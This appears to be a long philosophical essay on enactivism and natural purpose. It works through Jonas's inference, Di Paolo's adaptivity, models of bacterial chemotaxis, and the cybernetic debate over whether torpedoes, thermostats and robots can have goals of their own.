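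This is especially awkward for enactivists, because they hope to provide a new paradigm for cognitive science. Villalobos and Ward say that enactivists can either drop the Jonasian inference or work out a different conception of science that allows it. They recommend Maturana's theory as a possible framework for the first option. The theory describes living systems without attributing goals to them, as Maturana and Varela did in the 1970s, and Villalobos and Ward argue that it can still accommodate human experience.

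They do not rule out purposes altogether. In a reply to their critics, which Sachs quotes, they say that enactivists might one day explain how natural purposes emerge from processes that have none. They object that Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo do not see this as their task, but instead identify autopoiesis or adaptive dynamics with purposiveness, and so treat the dynamics as "already imbued with teleology".

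This is a fair description of Weber and Varela, but identifying one thing with another can help explain it. Physicists can justifiably identify the temperature of a gas with the motion of its molecules because doing so explains how gases behave. Enactivists would likewise have to show that precarious self-maintenance explains why an organism's activity can succeed or fail by the organism's own standard.

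Strict naturalism also has consequences that are hard to accept. In his thesis, Villalobos treats agency and teleology as projections by an observer, and he tentatively suggests that intentionality, the directedness of mental states at things, appears only with language. If so, a dog scratching at the door does not literally want to go out, and a baby crying for milk does not literally want it. Many people will be more confident that the baby wants milk than of any premise that implies otherwise.

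### Replies on behalf of Jonas

*Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, one of several commentaries published alongside the 2016 paper, argues that the word "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward are open to the same charge. The word can mean attributing human features to things that lack them, which is a mistake by definition, but whether amoebas lack concern is the point in dispute. It can also mean starting from the human case, a method that may or may not lead to mistakes. The charge therefore doesn't refute Jonas by itself, but it does require him to explain why the method is reliable for creatures so unlike us.

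*Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* goes further and proposes a "modern anthropomorphism", which it considers compatible with the already varied approaches of the life sciences. This could justify a biologist in trying out Jonas's ideas, but it gives her no reason to believe that they are true of bacteria. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* offers a different defence, that enactivists do try to give their claims about purpose a rigorous scientific justification. The work on closure and adaptivity is the clearest attempt, but if it succeeds, enactivists no longer need Jonas's inference. *Can the Lived Experience of Living Beings Be Approached through Inference?* (2016) holds that no inference, whether Jonas's or Maturana's, can solve the problem, and calls for a closer study of the basic experience of being alive.

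Hverven and Netland (2021) give the most detailed defence in *Projection or encounter?*, where they reconstruct Jonas's case from writings that enactivists rarely discuss. They first point out that natural science's rejection of purposes is a rule of method and does not prove that purposes do not exist. This is correct, and it matters to whether bacteria have goals. But it does less to answer Villalobos and Ward (2016), who complained that enactivists want to do science while breaking the rule.

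According to Hverven and Netland, Jonas also held that people contradict themselves by denying that purposes are real. Someone who argues that there are no purposes is trying to convince others, which is itself a purpose. This is an effective reply to anyone who extends strict naturalism to human beings, but it establishes only that human beings have purposes. Jonas relied on evolution to extend the conclusion to other species, since human minds have a history that began long before there were human beings. Evolution does make it unlikely that purposes began with our species, but new capacities also appear during evolution. Flying animals evolved from ancestors that could not fly, and purposes may likewise have evolved long after the first cell.

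Hverven and Netland say that for Jonas the concept of metabolism only marks out and points towards the beings that act purposively. To judge that they are purposive, we also have to encounter actual organisms. This makes the Jonasian inference look less like an inference. Someone who watches a dog strain towards its food sees that the dog wants it, without first studying her own hunger and reasoning by analogy. But people also see chasing and fleeing in simple shapes that move around a screen, so a perception of striving can be wrong. It is also hard to say what would count as an encounter with a bacterium, which nobody can see without a microscope.

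Hverven and Netland see problems in Jonas's position. He understood the inner life of other creatures by how far it is identical with human life. On that scale, a bacterium's concern can only be a fainter version of ours, not a concern of a quite different kind. *Encounter and Otherness* similarly defends Jonas only in part. It argues that he is accused somewhat wrongly of projecting human inwardness onto natural objects, but that the charge exposes ambiguities in what he says about encounters with others.

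Hueck, in *Empirical Access to Life's Teleological Force*, accepts more of the criticism. He says that inner experience gives us a general feeling of life but does not let us observe purposes in other organisms. He proposes another way to observe them, which he illustrates with drawings of a leaf of nipplewort, a common weed, at six stages of growth. The drawings do not show the changes between stages, so viewers have to imagine them. To get from the fifth shape to the sixth, for instance, they widen and round the blade and lengthen and thin the stalk. Hueck argues that in doing so, viewers create in thought the same changes that the plant goes through, and experience its formative power and its goal as real.

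However, the same exercise works with six photographs of a melting snowman. A viewer can fill in the gaps accurately and see where the series is heading, but becoming a puddle is not the snowman's goal. Hueck would say that the leaf differs because the processes in the bud are the basis for its later form. Biologists can establish that by studying buds, but whether the later form is a goal or only a result remains an open question.

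### Purpose without the appeal to experience

Sachs thinks that enactivists can give up Jonas's appeal to experience, at least when doing science. He argues that the organisational approach explains needful freedom in terms that a physicist could accept. Because a cell's constraints maintain one another, they buffer it against many outside changes, which makes it to some extent free. But the cell can maintain its constraints only by taking in energy and material, so it is also needy.

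He contrasts a living cell with a heated liquid. Under the right conditions, liquid heated from below forms a regular pattern of hexagonal currents called Bénard cells. The pattern constrains how the molecules move, but it does nothing to secure the heat it depends on. A living cell helps to secure the conditions it needs to exist by keeping its membrane working, finding energy and getting rid of waste. Jonas's mathematician could detect this difference, so it would have a principled way of telling an organism from a passing arrangement of particles.

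But Sachs has explained need in the sense of a requirement, whereas Jonas objected to the mechanistic theories of his day because they had no place for need in the sense of concern or interest. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a similar ambiguity in enactive definitions of value and normativity. Sachs concedes in a footnote that the organisational approach arguably identifies the kind of causation that grounds purpose without explaining how purpose emerges from systems that have none.

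He also suggests that Jonas's work might still have a place in enactivism as a philosophy of nature, which tries to make sense of scientific results as a whole and does not guide research. This would spare enactivist scientists the charge of anthropomorphism, but it would not help settle whether bacteria have goals, because the claim that they do needs the same support whether a scientist or a philosopher makes it.

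Enactivists can still defend a thin kind of purpose without appealing to experience. A cell's activity helps create the conditions under which that activity can continue, whether or not anybody is watching. An enactivist may call this continuation a goal. Maturana could have accepted the same facts without calling it a goal, so the disagreement here is largely about terminology.

The thin kind of purpose does not include a point of view, and it does not support Weber and Varela's claim that life is always subjective. The best evidence for purposes that somebody cares about still comes from humans, and evolution and behaviour give us good reason to attribute such purposes to dogs and other animals with nervous systems. The evidence for a bacterium is far weaker, because it shares our metabolism but has nothing like the brain that our caring depends on, as far as anyone can tell.

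## A bacterium swimming towards sugar: from self-maintenance to meaning

Many bacteria swim by rotating flagella, long filaments that stick out of the cell. The cell runs in a straight line when its flagella turn in a coordinated way; otherwise it tumbles on the spot and ends up pointing in a random direction. These two movements are enough to bring it to food. As Thompson describes it, the cell senses whether the concentration of sugar rises or falls as it swims. It keeps going while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it tumbles until it happens on a better direction. Biologists call this chemotaxis, meaning movement guided by chemicals.

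Enactivists treat chemotaxis as a minimal case of sense-making. Varela's example was sugar, which is food only for a cell that uses it. Thompson adds that sucrose is food only in relation to the whole cell, not because of how its molecules bind to others in the cell membrane. The cell swims up the gradient because sucrose is food for it and "more of it is better than less".

Part of this is easy to accept. Chocolate is far more poisonous to dogs than to people, so whether something is a poison depends on the animal, but is still a fact. Calling chocolate poisonous to dogs, though, only describes what it does to them. For sense-making, sucrose must also be good for the bacterium, and the bacterium must respond to it as good. Weber and Varela thought that self-production was enough for both.

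### Falling off a cliff

In 2005 Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis, a system's production of itself, does not explain why more sugar should be better for a bacterium. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, with no degrees in between. As long as it does, it remains in structural coupling with its surroundings, which means that the two keep influencing each other without destroying the system. A bacterium meets this condition in a weak sugar solution just as well as in a strong one. Di Paolo gives the example of an animal falling from a cliff. It still produces itself and is still coupled to its surroundings, so by this standard it is viable until it reaches the ground.

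The organisational approach, which bases purpose on the mutual dependence of an organism's parts, has the same difficulty. In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) points out that if self-production is all that counts, a system is either alive and achieving its goal or it isn't. A biologist could identify a threat only after the organism had failed to maintain itself.

Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity. He starts from the viability set, the range of states within which a system stays in existence. For a mammal these states involve temperature, water, blood sugar and much else, and the animal dies if it crosses the boundary of the set. At any moment its state is also drifting, towards the boundary or away from it, at some speed. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, quote Di Paolo's definition in full. It describes a capacity, which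 a system may have only in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings when it is close enough to the boundary. The definition has two clauses:

1. The system distinguishes drifts that approach the boundary from drifts that recede from it, and acts on them accordingly.
2. As a result, it weakens or reverses the drifts that approach the boundary, and so avoids crossing it.

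Suppose a cell holds 5 units of energy, burns 1 unit a minute and takes in 0.5 units a minute where it is. It dies at 0, and its viability set is every energy level above 0. Its energy is falling towards the boundary at 0 by 0.5 units a minute, so it has 10 minutes to live.

A merely robust cell can tolerate a range of conditions but does nothing about the drift, so it dies at minute 10. An adaptive cell detects the drift and, at minute 6 with 2 units left, moves to a spot where it takes in 1.5 units a minute. If the move takes no time or energy, the cell gains half a unit a minute and is back at 5 units by minute 12. If the best spot within reach had yielded only 0.8 units a minute, the drift would have slowed to 0.2 units a minute. The cell would then have lasted until minute 16, with time to move again.

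For the first 6 minutes, both cells have the same energy and produce themselves. They differ in what they would do as their energy runs down. The robust cell might also survive if a current happened to bring it sugar at minute 9, but its survival would have nothing to do with its being in danger.

Barandiaran and Egbert complain that Di Paolo's phrase "sufficiently close" to the boundary is ambiguous. The definition doesn't explain why the cell should move at 2 units and not at 4. If the richer spot were a 5-minute swim away through the same poor solution, the cell would lose a net 2.5 units on the way, so it would have to leave with more than 2.5. Whether the cell is too close to the boundary therefore depends on its speed and surroundings as well as its energy.

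### Degrees of danger, error and illness

The example simply stipulates that the cell dies at 0. Barandiaran and Egbert built a mathematical model of a cell in which the boundary follows from the chemistry. They let A stand for the concentration of a catalyst that represents the whole metabolism, and F for the concentration of food. The catalyst turns food into more catalyst, this reaction can also run backwards, and the catalyst decays. With the constants they chose, A changes at the rate

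$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 0.5\,F A^{2} - 0.075\,A^{3} - A$$

where the terms on the right stand for production, the backward reaction and decay. If F stays at 1.4, these terms balance when A is 0, about 1.76 or about 7.57. A cell that starts with more than 1.76 settles at 7.57. One that starts with less dwindles to nothing, because it has too little catalyst to replace what decays. If F stays below about 1.09, the cell dies however much catalyst it starts with.

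A cell can therefore be alive and already on course to die. Barandiaran and Egbert call such states precarious if more food could still save the cell, and terminal if it couldn't, for instance because the membrane can't let food in fast enough. For every precarious state they calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to safety. They call the resulting map the normative field. On this map, one state is worse than another if the cell needs a larger increase to escape it.

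The map can also be used to identify a cell's mistakes. Barandiaran and Egbert let simulated cells swim in a food gradient with slightly unreliable sensing. One cell started in a precarious state, moved towards the food, turned away from it for a while, reached safety, and slipped out again before returning for good. It survived despite its mistakes. Another started farther from the food and drifted slightly the wrong way. It was already swimming in the right direction when it became impossible to save. With autopoiesis alone, an observer could say only that the first cell survived and the second didn't.

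Illness can be explained similarly. Barandiaran applies the normative field to the parts of an organism and separates three kinds of dysfunction. A part may work in the right direction but too slowly, fail to work in the right direction, or have no effect on the organism's viability. In the energy example, a cell that detected the fall in energy only at 0.2 units could have as much energy as its healthy neighbour for most of its life. It would still be worse off, because it could survive fewer dangers.

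Adaptivity also separates behaving from merely being affected. A cell can reach a richer solution by swimming or by being carried there on a current. Its surroundings change in the same way, but the cell regulates the change only when it swims. Di Paolo reserves the word "behaviour" for this kind of regulation and builds his definition of agency on it. In the version he published with Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde in 2009, an agent is an autonomous system that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment according to norms established by its own conditions of viability. Barandiaran and Egbert note that we might say a bacterium has failed to swim up a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to say a planet has failed to follow its orbit.

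Bich revised the organisational approach along the same lines. Cells run some reactions only under certain conditions. They make ATP, the molecule that carries energy within the cell, when they are short of it, and they have enzymes dedicated to switching other enzymes on or off as conditions change. Bich thinks that self-production explains why an organism has a goal, and that this kind of regulation explains why it actively pursues one.

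### Why self-production is still necessary

Di Paolo thinks adaptivity can provide norms only in a system that produces itself. A regulator keeps some quantity within limits, but the limits could be anything. Suppose an experimenter decides that the cell's energy should stay above 3 units and fits the cell with a device that makes it move whenever the level drops below that. The device works, but dropping below 3 does the cell no harm, so 3 is a limit only for the experimenter. The cell dies at 0, when the processes that produce it stop. On Di Paolo's view, self-production provides the standard and adaptivity is the capacity to act on it, so a system needs both to have norms of its own.

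This does identify a limit that nobody chose. But an ice cube has one too, its melting point, and melting isn't bad for ice. Enactivists would answer that ice does nothing to avoid melting. Their case therefore depends on both a limit that isn't arbitrary and activity directed away from it, and the two have to be connected. If the cell avoided its limit for reasons unrelated to its self-production, having both would be a coincidence.

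### Does the sugar's being food move the bacterium?

For several decades biologists believed that the connection was missing in Varela's example. In the 1960s Julius Adler studied chemotaxis in *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) summarises his findings. The bacteria swam towards some chemicals they could not metabolise and ignored others that they metabolised extensively. Some mutants had lost their attraction to a chemical but could still metabolise it. Adler concluded that extensive metabolism of a chemical was neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction. Most biologists came to accept that receptors in the membrane bind the chemical and send a signal to the flagella, and that the state of the metabolism makes no difference in the short term.

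If that is right, an *E. coli* cell swims towards both sugar and indigestible attractants because they fit its receptors. Sugar's value to the metabolism explains only why natural selection favoured cells with such receptors. That is teleonomy, the evolutionary account that enactivists hoped to improve on. They can still say that the cell is making a mistake about the indigestible chemical by the standard of its own metabolic needs, but that standard doesn't affect where the cell swims.

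Barandiaran and Egbert concede that their own model has this flaw, because its cells sense food directly, whatever the state of their metabolism. They write that such a system can follow a norm "blindly". *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), by Barrett and two colleagues, offers a human parallel. High levels of radiation are bad for us, but we can't sense them, so the harm doesn't by itself make us leave.

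More recent experiments have partly restored the connection between metabolism and attraction. Egbert and colleagues report that the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its foods if it can't metabolise them. When researchers block its metabolism of one attractant, it loses its attraction to that chemical only. Even *E. coli* turned out to swim towards glycerol, which Adler had listed as a food that did not attract it.

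Egbert and colleagues simulated the extreme case, a bacterium that steers by its metabolism alone. Each simulated cell contains a catalyst that uses a source of energy and a source of material to make more of itself, and that also decays. The cell has no receptors, and its chance of tumbling is proportional to the concentration of the catalyst. A well-fed cell therefore tumbles so often that it stays roughly in place, while a hungry one runs farther between tumbles and wanders until it finds food.

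The researchers spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square and ran six experiments:

| What the researchers set up | What the cells did |
|---|---|
| One source of food | Gathered around it |
| The same source, with a second food spread evenly everywhere | Mostly stayed where they were, since they could feed anywhere |
| Two foods in different corners; halfway through, a chemical that blocks the metabolism of one | Left the corner with the blocked food and kept gathering at the other |
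| Food everywhere; halfway through, a toxin concentrated in one place | Moved away from the toxin |
| A food that is useless without a second compound, found only in a strip on the far side | Gathered at the food only after passing through the strip |
| Two resources with crossing gradients, and a toxin | Gathered where the combination let their metabolism run, not where either resource was most plentiful |

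The third and fifth experiments bear most directly on Varela's example. The food stays chemically the same throughout, but it attracts the cell only when the cell's metabolism can use it. An observer who calls it food is therefore naming the property that keeps the cell there. This cell illustrates Varela's claim better than the *E. coli* that Adler described.

### What a simulation can show

The simulation shows that a link between metabolism and movement could be enough for an organism to find food, avoid poison and weigh several chemicals at once, without receptors. Egbert and colleagues call it a "proof of concept" and do not claim that real bacteria work this way. They chose the reaction rates by hand, partly to produce the effects they were interested in. The simulated cells do not use up the food around them, and they use no energy to swim. The researchers point to a possible natural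 counterpart in fumarate, a product of metabolism that acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely. When they wrote, no one had tested whether bacteria actually steer by it.

The simulated cells also fit Di Paolo's definition only loosely. Its first clause requires a system to distinguish a drift towards the boundary from a drift away from it. These cells respond to how much catalyst they have, not to whether the amount is rising or falling. A cell whose supply has just begun to fail behaves exactly like a recovering cell with the same amount. Egbert and colleagues say that in later work they added a single reactant to the network and obtained cells that climb gradients, which comes closer to meeting the definition.

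Steering by metabolism alone isn't always best for survival either. A cell that responds only to its metabolism can't react to a poison until the poison has begun to harm it. In a later model, Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that basic forms of this strategy failed to prolong survival in some situations, and basic forms of responding only to the environment failed in others. A simple switch between the two combined them effectively. Experiments have found evidence of both kinds of mechanism in *E. coli*, so its need for sugar probably explains part of its movement towards sugar, and receptors shaped by selection explain the rest.

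A simulation can show what a cell organised in this way would do, but it cannot settle whether any of this amounts to purpose. The computer calculates concentrations and does not metabolise anything, so nothing in it is at risk. Whether the activity would also have value for a real cell depends on what enactivists mean by value.

### From regulation to value

Barrett argues that enactivists speak of norms in two ways. When they define norms precisely, the norms are purely negative. Such norms rule out leaving the viability set but do not rank the states inside it. Yet when enactivists discuss adaptation, growth and human experience, they seem to need positive values, which an organism could pursue even when it is in no danger.

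In the energy example, if the cell finds a spot where it takes in exactly the 1 unit a minute that it burns, it is no longer drifting, so Di Paolo's definition gives it no reason to move, even to a richer spot next to it. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the normative field is zero throughout the safe region, where "there is nothing that the system has to do". Di Paolo introduced adaptivity to explain why more sugar is better, which autopoiesis couldn't do. But adaptivity explains this only for a starving bacterium, and *E. coli* climbs gradients whether the local concentration is low or high. Barrett adds that, by Di Paolo's definition, whatever an organism does while it is safe apparently doesn't count as behaviour.

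An enactivist could reply that reserves protect a cell if the sugar runs out. A cell with 8 units would last 16 minutes in the original spot, while a cell with 5 would last 10, so the cell with 8 is safer. This seems right, and it would extend the graded norms into the safe region. But how much the extra energy helps depends on how likely the sugar is to run out, which is a fact about the pond, so the norm would no longer come from the organism's own organisation alone.

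The reply also keeps survival as the only thing that ultimately matters. Barrett doubts that a value of mere persistence can "scale up" to explain creativity and enjoyment, and thinks it has trouble even with growth. On his reading of Di Paolo, an organism under threat aims only to restore itself, and any improvement that results is a lucky accident. *The Challenge of Normativity* mentions a recent proposal to have organisms maximise quantities related to viability, but objects that such norms still only conserve an individual that already exists.

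Care of offspring is harder to explain as insurance. A female octopus typically guards her eggs without eating and dies at about the time they hatch. If anything an octopus does has a purpose, this does, and it shortens her life. Similarly, some bacteria respond to infection by a virus by shutting down or killing themselves before it can multiply, which protects the cells around them. The response is regulated, but it takes the bacterium out of its viability set. So regulation does not always promote the organism's own survival. Enactivists who say that survival is still the bacterium's own goal have to derive this from self-production, a step that Weber and Varela mostly asserted.

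Evolutionary biologists don't have this difficulty, because genes for guarding eggs or for timely cell death can spread by helping relatives that carry them. Enactivists have tried to keep the norms within the individual by allowing that one organism can have several selves. A habit or a social role may sustain itself much as a metabolism does. Mojica, in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, objects that this still treats every norm as a form of self-maintenance. If organisms are primarily moved to maintain themselves, it is unclear how they could act on a norm that isn't about them.

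The norm might instead belong to a larger unit, such as the octopus and her eggs. But this unit fails Di Paolo and Thompson's test for operational closure, because the eggs depend on the mother but nothing in her depends on them. An ant colony might pass, because the workers feed the queen and she produces the workers.

Enactivists could accept that evolution supplies some of an organism's purposes and still hold that only self-maintaining beings can have purposes. The octopus does maintain herself, but her survival doesn't explain what she is trying to do when she guards her eggs. Enactivists would then need a further reason to think that whatever does explain it couldn't also give goals to something that doesn't maintain itself.

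## The homing torpedo: why feedback is said not to be enough

A homing torpedo does not maintain itself, but it pursues a ship much as a predator pursues its prey. Its sensors pick up a signal from the target, such as propeller noise, and its controller moves the rudder to point the torpedo at the source, even as the ship turns. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) described such machines as "intrinsically purposeful". Jonas replied that the purpose belonged only to the people who used the torpedo, and enactivists later turned his reply into an argument about robots.

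Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. During the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as narrowing the gap between a present state and an intended one. The paper he and Bigelow wrote with Rosenblueth helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

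### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth and his co-authors proposed to study things from the outside, by comparing what goes into them with what comes out. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They did not consider all machines purposeful. The designer of a roulette wheel wants it to behave at random. A clock is useful, but its hands do not move towards any final state. A gun can hit a target, but someone can just as well fire it at nothing. The torpedo differs from these because signals from the target guide it as it travels.

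Engineers call this negative feedback, which means that the machine's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next. Suppose that the torpedo corrects its course once a second, and that the ship is so far away that its direction hardly changes. If the torpedo turns each time by *k* times its current error *e*, the error after the turn is

$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n$$

With *k* at 0.5, an error of 20 degrees shrinks to 10, then 5, then 2.5. With *k* at 2.5, the torpedo turns too far. An error of 20 degrees to the left becomes 30 degrees to the right and then 45 to the left, and the swings grow until the torpedo misses.

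Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movements.

The feedback account also avoided the old objection, later raised by Maturana and Varela, that an observer who speaks of purpose explains an earlier state by a later one. The torpedo responds to its current error, not to a collision that has yet to happen. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "teleology" to mean purpose controlled by feedback, and in that sense it is compatible with determinism.

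Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that the words "may be interpreted" in their definition of purposeful behaviour were vague. They defended the concept of purpose by pointing to human action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass does not decide which muscles to contract, so she selects a purpose, not a movement. They considered this a physiological fact. Jonas also started from the human case, but he extended purpose to whatever shares our metabolism, whereas they extended it to whatever shares our way of correcting errors.

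### Jonas's reply

Jonas published his critique of cybernetics in 1952. As Sachs explains, Jonas saw that a single account of machines, animals and thought would have ended the division between mind and matter.

Jonas imagined a torpedo with a human pilot. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is her instrument. If engineers replace her with a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder, the torpedo may follow exactly the same course. But Jonas saw no reason to think that the regulator, or the torpedo as a whole, had acquired her purpose. He thought that purposive action requires sensing, moving and a centre of "concern" between them.

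According to Jonas, an organism has such a centre because its existence depends on its activity. A feedback machine may be running or at rest, but "in either state the machine exists". A robot with a flat battery, for example, is still the same robot and can be recharged later. An organism has to keep going, because "to be going is its very existence". In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) call the organism's mode of existence "being by doing" and the machine's "being by being".

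The contrast is less sharp than Jonas made it. Clinics freeze human embryos in liquid nitrogen, which practically stops their metabolism, and some embryos frozen for more than 20 years have developed into healthy children. So an embryo can apparently exist at rest too. Jonas could answer that a thawed embryo must keep going or die, while a torpedo at its normal working temperature can sit idle for years. The two would still differ, but only in what each needs under its normal working conditions.

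The fact that a torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds doesn't settle whether the goal is its own or the navy's. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but few people would conclude that defending the hive was not the bee's own goal. Jonas therefore also has to claim that nothing matters to the torpedo.

The two sides also used "intrinsic" differently. Rosenblueth and colleagues, contrasting the torpedo with the gun, meant that pursuing a target is part of how the torpedo works. They did not say that the torpedo cares about the ship. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds that cybernetics inherited this ambiguity about intrinsic and extrinsic purpose from behaviourist philosophy and psychology. Nahas sides with the critics of cybernetics, arguing that a goal must originate in an agent and that philosophers should explain the purposes of artefacts by those of agents,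 not the other way round.

Nahas defines agents as systems that pursue a way of life through many activities that fit together over the life cycle. An octopus that starves while she guards her eggs fits this definition better than one based on self-maintenance. One can therefore agree with Jonas that a goal needs an agent but disagree with him about what makes something an agent.

### The argument against machine purposes

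In 2003 Di Paolo applied Jonas's reply to robots. Froese and Ziemke quote his conclusion that only figuratively can we say "that a robot cares about what it is doing", and they develop his argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has goals of its own only if it is an individual to which things can matter.
2. A system is such an individual only if it continually produces and maintains itself under precarious conditions.
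3. Ordinary robots, like thermostats and torpedoes, do not do this. Other people have determined what they are, and they go on existing whether or not they operate.
4. So any goals that we find in their behaviour are not their own, but come from designers, users or observers.

The argument is valid, and its description of ordinary robots is accurate. A critic therefore has to deny either that only an individual to which things matter can have goals, or that only self-maintaining systems are such individuals.

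Froese and Ziemke hold that intrinsic teleology requires autonomy, and that sense-making requires both autonomy and adaptivity, the capacity to detect and counteract a drift towards breakdown. Adaptivity turns the all-or-nothing norm of self-production into a graded one.

They do not claim that the two requirements are sufficient for intentional agency, and they expect research on emotions, goals and social cognition to add more. A machine could therefore meet both and still not be an agent, so the requirements are more useful for ruling out agency in a machine than for establishing it.

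Froese and Ziemke also concede in a note that precarious existence does not logically entail a meaningful perspective. They propose to judge the claimed link by the coherence of the theory it makes possible. That is reasonable for a hypothesis, but it only weakly supports the view that precariousness is *necessary*. The people and animals to which we most confidently attribute goals are all precarious, but they also all have evolutionary ancestors and nervous systems. A theory that treated one of those as necessary instead could be just as coherent.

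Enactivists did not always exclude robots. *The Embodied Mind*, by Varela, Thompson and Rosch, praised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's work as a "fully enactive approach to AI". His robots had no detailed internal model of their surroundings and instead responded to them directly, through close loops between sensors and motors. By 2009, Froese and Ziemke thought that many researchers would no longer describe this work as fully enactive, partly because such robots lack autonomy and adaptivity. Enactivists had by then adopted ideas from Jonas and made self-maintenance one of their requirements. Brooks had also come to suspect that engineers were overlooking some general truth about living systems.

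### Hunger, thirst and the edge of a table

The computer scientist Stan Franklin wrote that the one overriding concern of any autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke reply that a designer gave the thermostat its agenda, so its "concern" is a metaphor. In their view, feedback does not make the concern literal, because the thermostat would still exist if it never switched the heating on again.

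Froese and Ziemke say the same of a robot that the cognitive scientist Domenico Parisi described, which has two inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think it misleading to say the robot wants to drink. An engineer could swap the two labels without changing anything in the robot.

Swapping the labels "hunger" and "thirst" would change nothing in the robot, but swapping the words in a textbook would change nothing in an animal either. The important difference is what the signals are connected to. An animal's thirst normally indicates a shortage of water that will eventually kill it. The robot's thirst input indicates a quantity that a researcher chose, and the robot does not fall apart if it never drinks.

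Paul Bourgine and John Stewart propose a harder case. They call a system cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that satisfy a "viability constraint", and they imagine a robot on a table that must neither stand still nor fall off. The robot is cognitive by their definition but does not produce itself, so they conclude that cognition does not require self-production. Froese and Ziemke respond by adding a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. By the same definition, it would then stop being cognitive as soon as it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot and the rule matters only to the experimenter.

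Enactivists are right about the middle of the table, and the rule against standing still is just as arbitrary. But a fall from the edge could break the robot whatever anybody had decided. The robot therefore acts to avoid a limit that nobody chose, which is close to what enactivists say about a bacterium. They can answer that the robot would be safe if it stopped in the middle of the table, whereas a bacterium is always running down. This is a real difference, but it is not obvious why a danger has to be constant before avoiding it can count as a goal.

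Froese and Ziemke also object to Bourgine and Stewart's definition of an action as any interaction that changes a system's surroundings or its relation to them. By that definition, the robot acts even when somebody tilts the table and it slides, because its relation to the table changes just as it does when it drives. Froese and Ziemke prefer Di Paolo's view that a system behaves only when the system itself regulates the change. This improves the definition but does not exclude the robot, because a robot that senses the edge and steers away is regulating its movement, and ordinary feedback is enough for that.

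### Adding a value system

An engineer might try to give a robot goals by adding a part that rates how well the robot is doing and adjusts its behaviour to raise the rating. According to a theory associated with the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, brains contain parts like this, called "value systems", which evolution has specified before birth. A value system for reaching, for example, would become active when the hand came close to its target.

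Di Paolo and colleagues object that a value system cannot be the source of value. They imagine a mutation that makes an animal's value system rate poison as good. If the rating created the value, the poison would be good for the animal even while killing it. They also mention a patient who takes ever larger doses of a medicine until his body cannot survive without it. The medicine has become good for him in a new way because his whole metabolism has changed, not because part of his brain has rated it differently. Froese and Ziemke think that a value system in a robot only makes the connection between sensors and motors more complicated.

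The poison example shows that rating something as good does not make it good *for* an animal. But the mutant would still seek out poison because of its mistaken rating. People also pursue things that harm them. A value system might therefore give a machine goals even if it could not make anything good or bad for the machine.

Di Paolo and colleagues also tested whether value systems work, using a simulated robot with two wheels and two on-off light sensors. They produced a small neural network to control it with an evolutionary algorithm, which selects and varies the most successful controllers over many generations. The network had to steer the robot to a series of lights and output a signal that rose as the robot made progress.

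The signal closely tracked the robot's distance from the light, yet the part of the network that produced it responded only positively to the left sensor and negatively to the right one. This worked only because of how the robot moved. It turned right until it detected the light, approached with the light passing in and out of the right sensor's range, and then circled the light with only the left sensor on.

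The researchers then let the connections between the sensors and the motors change to maximise the signal. The robot's performance soon got worse, and it ended up moving in a large circle that avoided the light, because that produced the highest signal. The signal had measured success only while the robot was not learning from it. Di Paolo and colleagues call this change in what a signal indicates "semantic drift".

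The experiment is good evidence that a robot cannot always learn to succeed from a signal that tracks success, but it is not evidence that a robot with a value system has no goals of its own. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that value systems have worked in robots with rigid wiring and a limited range of behaviour, and those robots don't maintain themselves either. A defender of feedback could even say that the simulated robot ended up with a goal, which was to raise the signal rather than to reach the light.

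### Does it matter where a goal came from?

Froese and Ziemke say that a thermostat's goals are not its own because a designer imposed them. But evolution shaped our hunger, our fears and our affection for our children, and we still consider them our own.

An enactivist could reply that a torpedo has designers who want it to hit ships, whereas evolution has no goals, so our goals can only be our own. But a goal can belong to more than one party. Parents who want a musician in the family may raise their daughter to love music, and her love of music is still her own.

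Sachs draws a different reply from the organisational approach. He argues that natural selection can act only where there are already organisms that maintain themselves, so it explains why particular traits spread but not why there are purposive beings at all. This may be right about the first cells if they had purposes, but whether they did is the point in dispute. The argument also does not show that selection played no part in giving the octopus her goal of guarding her eggs.

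Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote in 1943 that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, even one "synthesized in a laboratory". This suggests a better way to test whether origins matter. A synthesized cat would have designers, who might have made it to catch mice. But if it was physically just like any other cat, it would be strange to deny that it wanted to catch the mouse. Conversely, if a torpedo's control circuit came about by chance, enactivists would still not credit the torpedo with goals of its own.

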